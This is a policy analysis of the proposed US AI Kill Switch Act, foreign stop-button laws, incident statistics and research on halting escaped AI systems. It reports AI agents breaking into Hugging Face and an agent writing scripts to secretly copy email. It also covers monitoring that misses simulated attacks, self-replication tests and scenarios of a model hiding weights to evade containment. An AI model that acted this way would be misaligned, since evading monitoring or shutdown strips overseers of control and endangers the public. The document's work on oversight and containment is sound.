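An operator that ignores the federal practices of October 2026 breaks no law. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found no American law written for AI that lets an official order the shutdown of a running system. When the government wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June, it had to use export controls. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep a kill switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

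According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the government's shutdown order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

### Which companies and what capability

The House bill covers a model if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a model, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the model or product in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

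One such product is enough to qualify a company, and the duty then seems to extend to all its models that meet the cost test. A newcomer would be exempt at first, however capable its model, because it would have no revenue from the year before. CISA, part of Homeland Security, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so it could close this gap.

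Each company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the system down

Anadolu Agency also lists milder measures among the requirements, such as cutting a model's computing power or moving customers to an earlier version. But the Act's text only tells officials to consider these measures when they write the rules.

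### What would allow an order

The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
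- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any damage, so the government could issue an order before anyone is hurt. The fourth kind is very broad. A coding agent that skips tests to finish sooner is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, though any order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

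Despite this breadth, the bill might not cover the two cases that prompted it. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law against Anthropic's models. But the reason the government gave in June was a jailbreak, which users do to a model. Nobody had reported that Fable 5 was pursuing goals of its own or had caused deaths, so the bill probably wouldn't have authorised that order either.

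The July attack raises a different problem, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The model's release status seems the easier issue to resolve, since the definition of a covered model depends on cost, not release. As for the test, the government could argue that it ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing," and CISA's power to update definitions doesn't extend to that term. Congress would do better to exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

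### No deadline for the stop and no drill

The bill sets no time limit for stopping the system. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable." Officials would then verify the stop through an audit, operating data or an inspection. This check is a strength because OpenAI found another version of its research model still running six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

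The bill doesn't expressly require drills either, and the audit comes only after an order, so the first full test of a company's switch could be the emergency itself. A clause on minor violations makes this worse by excusing a breach caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch fails in an emergency might owe nothing if it repairs the switch within that time. Since the 30 days start at discovery, they don't start for a company that never tests its switch. CISA might be able to fix this by requiring tests in its rules.

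The penalty is up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both penalties require notice and the opportunity for a hearing. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks of income from the model. A hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year would make that much in three and a half hours, so the fine alone might not persuade it to stop. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

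A company that objects could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

### Where the bill stands

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. The tracking site PolicyRisk lists 11 cosponsors by October 5, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3.

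If that fails, its prospects may improve. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. As introduced, a separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject any federal law that stops states from going further.

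### Stop buttons in other laws

California came close to requiring a kill switch two years earlier. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, the shutdown requirement would also have applied to operators of large computing clusters. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Perez regards the AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation.

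Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, to let a human overseer bring them to a safe halt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but no public authority can press the button. A separate article lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

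The Act doesn't define a safe state, although a stopped machine can still be dangerous and an interrupted agent can leave hidden problems. Perez gives the example of a freight train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. When its locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people.

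| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop, or must act | Who can order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | In committee |
| California SB 1047 | Developers and some cluster operators | Nobody outside the company | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | No public authority | Enacted |
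| Korea's informatization act | Whoever receives a request, unless they have good cause to refuse | The head of any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Enacted |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers, after a serious incident | State agencies, when necessary | Enacted |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Providers that discover a major security threat | Regulators | Enacted |

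China's approach relies on the provider to act first. Under its 2026 rules for human-like AI services, a provider must have an emergency response plan, and if it discovers a major security threat, it must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can have a service suspended and, if the provider refuses to make corrections, order the provider to stop the service. Under China's broader 2023 rules on generative AI, suspension comes only after milder steps such as warnings and an order to correct the fault. Perez observes that these rules aim mainly at controlling information, so they are a poor model for stopping an agent that is breaking into computers.

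Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully covers how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they should preserve or when the system may run again.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined how AI incidents have ended, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his method and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They removed incidents in which AI was only incidental, then recorded what had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm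 himself.

This left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

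A stop is an interruption of the system. An apology, a later patch or a withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count. This distinction is hard to apply. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car had killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a child. Both operators acted after the injury and prevented further ones.

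In about 80% of incidents, the two AI coders agreed on what had stopped the system. Most answers were "nothing," so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share coded "nothing" to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the coders had agreed and changed five, so agreement between the two models doesn't guarantee that they are right.

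A larger problem is that the database can miss cases where an operator stops a system before it does harm, because there may be nothing to report. If 1,000 such stops went unrecorded (an invented figure), counting them would cut the no-stop share from 80% to 44%. The 80% fairly describes publicly reported incidents, but it isn't the chance that a harmful system will keep running.

It also contains little about agents. Most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes and biased scoring. Only 120 involve systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles and robots. Perez found just two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. One was Grok's fixation on South Africa in May 2025, but xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, so it looks more like a bad instruction than resistance.

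### Missing authority or a missing switch

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle but that either the legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. This split seems to support giving officials more power, but it depends heavily on one coding rule, which treats harm from AI-made content spread on platforms as a legal gap.

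The result reverses among agents, where technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and Perez hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so the evidence is weak. Still, it suggests that the bill's duty to maintain a kill switch matters more for agents than the power to order its use. OpenAI's experience in July is consistent with this, since the company was willing to stop its agents but had no tool that could find and halt them all.

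### Can an order arrive within minutes?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary is very unlikely to issue an order within minutes. The Secretary would have to learn of the incident, decide that it met the definition and consult two other officials. The company would then have to check that the order was genuine and carry it out.

The first step could take the longest, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. California and New York require disclosure within 24 hours when a serious incident threatens imminent death or injury, but neither state's law gives the recipient power to stop the model.

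Suppose everything goes well and a company calls CISA ten minutes after its own alarm. Officials take 20 minutes to decide and 15 to consult, and the company needs five to verify the order and one to carry it out. These invented times total 51 minutes, about twice as long as the July agents took to start sharing Hugging Face's leaked credentials. The company could also have used the first ten minutes to stop the system itself.

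Real orders have taken longer. Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon first called officials. Aviation regulators have much more practice, but in March 2019 the US regulator did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX until two days after China had. It acted on evidence from the days following the second crash.

To order a shutdown, officials also need to know whom to order. Until July 20 nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, so no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop them before then without first tracing them to the company.

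Government power is better suited to the period after the first hour. The government could keep a system off when the company wants to restart too early, or make the company prove that every copy has stopped. For the first minutes, regulators could approve in advance the conditions for an automatic stop, so that the company's software acts at once and officials review the decision later.

### Several powers in place of one switch

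Perez argues that a single kill switch can't control an agent because no one party controls every layer where someone can stop it. If the AI Kill Switch Act had been law in July, officials could have given orders to OpenAI but probably not to Modal, whose cloud hosted the agents' outside base, unless Modal also qualified as an AI company.

He would therefore require each party to keep the ability to stop its own part and to agree on a plan before deployment. Existing rules and proposals call for each company to plan for its own system, but they don't call for a matching government plan. Under his proposal, an agency could also give emergency orders to the companies that supply computing, host models or connect agents to their tools. Regulators and outside evaluators would get enforceable access to the evidence. Because some stops will still fail, he also wants backups, such as a manual control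 on machines that an agent operates.

The alternative to legal duties is voluntary cooperation. Security companies and internet registries cooperated this way to fight the Conficker computer worm from 2008, and a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." This lack of authority is a good argument for legal duties, although a plan that involves five companies also needs staff on call around the clock at all five. We can't tell from Perez's incident data whether layered powers would work, because no country has tried them.

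Giving more people authority doesn't ensure they will use it either, so Perez's plan would need drills as well as buttons. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later.

### Companies that wait and officials who overreact

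The main argument for giving governments this power is that companies have financial reasons to delay a shutdown. Many current rules leave the company to judge whether the danger is serious enough. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a business using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the business relies largely on the provider for the information. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal."

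Supporters also stress that companies need to be ready for a shutdown. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. This is the stronger part of their case because it holds even if the government never orders a shutdown.

Officials have skewed incentives too. Suppose a shutdown would prevent $1 billion of harm if the alarm is true, and would cost the company and its customers $250 million (invented figures). Ordering it makes sense if the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being true. An official who gives the harm full weight but feels only a tenth of the shutdown's cost, through criticism, would order it at 2.5%. Officials can also be too slow, as the 737 MAX suggests. The US was the last major aviation regulator to ground the plane.

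An administration could also misuse the power against a company it dislikes. The bill defines loss of control loosely enough to supply a pretext, and the Secretary who gives the order also hears the first appeal. The bill's safeguards are a report to Congress, a proportionality requirement and court review. These could expose an abusive order, but it might stay in force for weeks, and the order has no expiry date. Perez would make each order state its reasons, lapse after a short time unless officials show a fresh need, and set conditions for restarting. Aviation shows that setting restart conditions is practical. After two battery incidents in 2013, Boeing's 787 could fly again once operators had modified the battery by an approved method.

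A broad order can do lasting damage even if a court rejects it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

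### Dependent services and forged orders

Soon after the bill appeared, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would hurt businesses that build on a model but had no part in the shutdown. The bill requires officials to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but not when they issue emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. An official could therefore comply by ordering a complete shutdown after a grave incident without asking which hospitals use the model. Adding the same duty to the emergency power would be easy, and a list of critical customers prepared in advance would keep the delay short.

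Attackers could also exploit a legal duty to obey stop orders by forging one. A convincing forgery could take a rival's service offline or disable an AI system that was defending a network. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who plausibly asks can be "commandeered as easily as halted." The bill leaves the switch with each company, so there is no central switch for attackers to seize, but the bill sets no method for proving that an order is genuine. Companies and CISA could agree on one beforehand, with named contacts and a second channel for confirmation, and include it in their drills. Otherwise, staff would have to either obey an order that might be forged or spend the first minutes of a real emergency looking for someone who could confirm it.

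## Stopping a system that runs beyond its operator's machines

A shutdown order works only if the company that receives it controls the machines. If a model copied its weights to rented or hijacked computers, the copy would keep running after the developer switched off all its own data centres. There is no public evidence that a frontier model (one of the most capable) has sustained itself this way. Researchers have still worked out how governments might respond, with measures ranging from cutting one building's power to detonating nuclear weapons in space.

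For each measure, the operator needs to know how fast it works, what else it breaks, whether anyone can rehearse it and whether it reaches every copy of the system.

### Outside processes and outside copies

The July 2026 agents used an outside company's machines as a base, but the model directing them still ran at OpenAI. Without that model, the scripts they left outside couldn't have made new plans. A copy of the weights running outside OpenAI would be much harder to stop because it could make new plans itself.

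AI agents have already broken into systems and out of them, but full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical in October, according to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026). Later incidents don't seem to have changed this. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times, November 26) describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

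An escaped frontier model would need a lot of hardware, since companies split such models over many chips, but smaller models need much less. At half a byte per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model), a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped home computer. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models of this size or smaller, which could do many of the separate tasks that self-replication requires but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic also demonstrated replication across a simplified test network.

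The tests used 15 cheap Android TV boxes, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the announcement. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News that it was possible, but not guaranteed, that AI models would spread autonomously. The evidence supports planning for a self-replicating model but doesn't show that one is about to appear.

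Anthropic thinks such a replicator might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. That would give responders more time than Hugging Face had in July, but they would need to be very thorough. If d is the doubling time and a clean-up leaves a share s of the copies running, the replicator returns to its former size after

d × log₂(1/s).

If the copies double every three days, removing 90% of them sets their growth back by about ten days, and removing 99% sets it back by about 20. To keep the number falling, responders would have to remove more than half of the copies every three days. These figures assume that the copies can still find vulnerable devices, so fixing those devices may have a more lasting effect than deleting more copies. Tom's Guide quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems and prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay."

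### Noticing an escape and deciding to act

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments and developers would need in order to detect, escalate and contain such an incident. The researchers work at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments.

Detection currently depends on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. Models may behave differently in tests, and people can modify openly available models without any oversight. Monitoring also misses attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic put 40 specially designed simulated attacks through its monitoring ten times. The monitoring never caught 20 of them, and it caught only eight of them all ten times.

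The developer could not observe a copy running elsewhere. A cloud provider or a victim would probably notice it first, and might not recognise it as AI. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments to track computing resources and help companies share information.

Officials could also mistake ordinary faults for the work of an AI system. In November 2026, unrelated faults disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News a technology contact thought AI could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% certain the faults weren't cyberattacks. Investigators traced the faults to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary would issue shutdown orders.

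Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale that could help. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems. The signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Governments could agree on an action for each level, but containment would have to start well before Level 5.

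Somani and colleagues similarly argue that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider firewalls and malware detection necessary but possibly insufficient. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and practise their escalation procedures regularly.

### Accidents, adversaries and three classes of response

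*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute, covers which responses suit which kinds of incident, but not how to detect them. It separates accidents from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, for example, several AI systems might react to one another faster than people can intervene, as in a stock-market flash crash.

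For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. For adversaries, he recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, which responders keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Accident | Adversary |
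|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automated kill switches, sealed test environments, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | National emergency shutdowns, splitting networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power |
| 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Cutting off power and production |

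He proposes moving up to a stronger class of measure once the incident has done about as much damage as that measure would. Suppose splitting a national network costs $50 billion, and an unchecked incident would do $200 billion of harm (invented figures). Waiting until the harm reaches $50 billion brings the total loss to $100 billion, twice the cost of acting at the start. But if the incident would have ended by itself after $10 billion of harm, waiting saves $40 billion.

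Under this rule, the loss is never more than twice that of the best choice in hindsight, if harm builds up gradually and the measure works as well later as it would have at first. A system that copies itself breaks the second condition, because each day of waiting leaves more copies to find. For such a system, acting on the expected harm, as the pausing rule does, is better than waiting for the damage to accumulate.

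The framework also requires responders to tell an accident from an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how. Responders who aren't sure could disconnect the system quickly, as they would in an accident, and then be as cautious about reconnecting it as they would be with an adversary.

Circuit breakers should disconnect by default if someone compromises them. Control Room has the same fail-closed design, but the stakes are much higher when the breaker controls a country's network. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. Yet he suggests that the people who run infrastructure may need a protocol for shutting it down if they can't reach anyone in charge. An ordinary communications failure could also cut them off, so the protocol would need other evidence of an attack before it took effect.

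### Finding the machines and cutting their power

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the steps of an emergency shutdown. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mostly about how governments could stop dangerous AI development altogether, but an appendix covers systems that are already out of control.

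Responders first have to find the hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. They also try to limit the system's spread by denying it new resources. Cloud providers, financial services and freelancing sites could check that each customer is a real, identifiable person, and governments could urge the public not to help the system. The customer checks take time to set up, so they need to be in place before an emergency.

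Barnett and colleagues consider shutting the system down relatively straightforward if it runs only in known data centres. Large data centres usually have batteries and generators, so responders would need to do more than cut the grid supply. Shutting off all power would also stop every other customer's work in the building. The operator can rehearse the procedure on one hall at a time and measure how long it takes.

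The same method does little against copies on home computers or a network of hijacked devices. Barnett and colleagues say that tracing those could be effectively impossible, and they aren't sure that shutting down such a system is technically feasible. Location records for AI chips would help with data centres. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments as ready to implement, but chips that securely report their own location don't yet have functional prototypes.

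The system may start again when the power comes back on. Gruetzemacher therefore requires a separate step to remove the threat before responders lift containment. In his most elaborate scenario, a model splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when it detects that containment is ending. He concedes that running a model this way might take too much computation and be very slow.

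A more likely problem is that ordinary software restarts automatically and brings the model back. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a safe mode that allows diagnosis but not normal operation. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the model would not come back, though he doubts anyone would pay for that except after a near-existential disaster.

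### Chips that need permission to run

A shutdown mechanism built into AI chips could stop an escaped model even if no one knew where it was running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. Each chip could store a licence with an expiry date. An authority would sign renewals with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip would stop working without a current licence.

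The authority would stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, so the delay would depend on how long each licence lasts. With weekly licences, an escaped model could run for up to seven more days. Hourly licences would cut that to an hour, but a fault in the licensing service lasting more than an hour could stop every chip, including those a hospital relies on. OpenAI faced the same trade-off in deciding how long its engines may store a job's permission. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep an escaped model running.

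A simple licence also applies to everything on the chip, so the authority couldn't stop one model without stopping the others. It wouldn't affect chips made without the mechanism, and CNAS acknowledged that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to ensure that all of those chips include it. Even then, the licence wouldn't stop a small model spreading across TV boxes.

According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enforced limits their lowest readiness rating, which means no working prototype exists. Both can be true if existing chips can check a permission but can't yet withstand a determined attacker with physical access to the chip. In contrast, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to controls at the data-centre level.

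According to TechRadar, OpenAI's Richard Ho's requirements for future hardware include kill switches, sensors that detect abnormal behaviour, and protected ways of running code on the chips. MuleSoft's kill switch is software, so it couldn't stop a copy of an AI system running outside its customers' accounts.

Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic permission from infrastructure that people control, and that hardware or firmware should enforce this requirement. He also wants large power systems to have a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network.

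### Disconnecting the internet

When the copies are too widespread to find, governments might try to cut the connections between them. Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect. It excluded local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its pessimistic findings don't apply to them. Vermeer considered three ways of shutting down the internet.

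**Routes.** Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automated systems might detect the withdrawal and reverse it. If only the American providers withdrew their announcements, the country might be cut off from the rest of the world.

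**Names.** DNS, which matches website names to numerical addresses, has 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters on US territory, which makes shutting them down the easiest of the three options to organise. Many other servers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. Most people would then be unable to use the internet, but a capable AI system could avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses it needs.

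More than 1,000 internet exchange points link networks, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still work, so a system that copies itself would spread more slowly but wouldn't stop. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

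All three would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems that depend on the internet. They would only separate the copies, so responders would still have to find and delete each one, without the internet to coordinate the work.

A partial disconnection could be more useful. Gruetzemacher notes that disrupting a system doesn't require a complete shutdown, though he expects some spread to continue. If responders know that an outbreak is mostly in one company or region, they can isolate that part and keep the rest of the network available for the response.

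### Electromagnetic pulses and AI sent to fight AI

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The fast part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, which would cut the induced voltage to 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that buildings housing large computing facilities would protect their electronics particularly well.

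One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people also need, than to computers inside buildings. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know the targets, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better.

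His third measure is to use AI against AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would delete the rogue system wherever it found it. Either would have to break into other people's computers, and a program designed to spread by itself could become a second emergency. The vermin could carry a kill switch, but the rogue system might find it and use it.

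Restricting what a hunter could do would make it easier to trust, but might also leave it too weak to win. Its important advantage would be computing power, since it could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer judges AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, although they are highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, would use them mainly after containment, to remove what remains of the rogue system, because they can't quickly cut a system off from the machines and power it needs.

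### Whether anyone can rehearse the drastic measures

The table applies the four questions to each measure. Several answers are judgements, because nobody has used any of these measures against an escaped AI system.

| Measure | State of development | Speed | What else it breaks | Rehearsal | Copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a known data centre | Possible now | Probably minutes once someone gives the order | Other services in the building | One hall at a time | Those in the building |
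| Refuse chip licences | Design | Up to the length of a licence | Everything on the chips | On a small cluster | Those on licensed chips |
| Shut down the internet | Parts exist, no global switch | About a day for names, uncertain for the rest | Banking, public safety, industry | Small sections only | Separates copies without stopping them |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Weapons exist, effect uncertain | Each pulse is immediate, but many need gaps | Power and communications across regions | Planning only | Those on vulnerable machines |
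| Countering AI | Concept | Unknown | Possibly any machine it enters | In a sealed network | Unknown |

The measures meant for the worst emergencies are the hardest to test. An operator can shut down one data hall and confirm that it has stopped, but no government would disconnect the world's internet as a test. Vermeer thinks the effects of an electromagnetic pulse probably can't be known without setting one off. At Knight Capital, a much smaller change spread the fault it was supposed to fix, so a government should be very doubtful that a global shutdown would work as planned the first time. It might also hesitate too long, because it would be weighing certain damage against an uncertain benefit.

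Governments can still rehearse parts of these measures, starting with the decision to use them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, and asked them to advise the President. Participants' need to establish who or what was behind the attack proved central. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants' priorities included agreeing on escalation thresholds before a crisis.

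Technical staff can practise too. A network provider can isolate one section at a quiet hour, and a chip maker could let the licences on a small cluster expire. Researchers can test a countering AI against a copy of a rogue model in a sealed network, although sealed networks can leak, as the July agents showed.

Practicing each part of a large shutdown matters because many parts must work together. If a plan requires 20 exchange points to disconnect and each has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 36%. Raising each site's chance to 99.5% through drills would raise the chance that all succeed to about 90%. These figures hold only if the sites succeed or fail independently. In a real shutdown, the first disconnections might cut off contact with the staff responsible for the rest. Teams could rehearse for this by running the drill over radio or satellite phones.

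None of this would show how a hostile system would respond, or what would happen to a country that lost its network for a week. Gruetzemacher therefore puts much of his emphasis on making shutdowns less damaging, for example by preparing food and medicine supplies that work without digital networks. Under the pausing rule, officials could then justify a shutdown on weaker evidence, because it would do less harm. The supplies would also help after an ordinary blackout or cyberattack, and a region can test them without switching anything off elsewhere.
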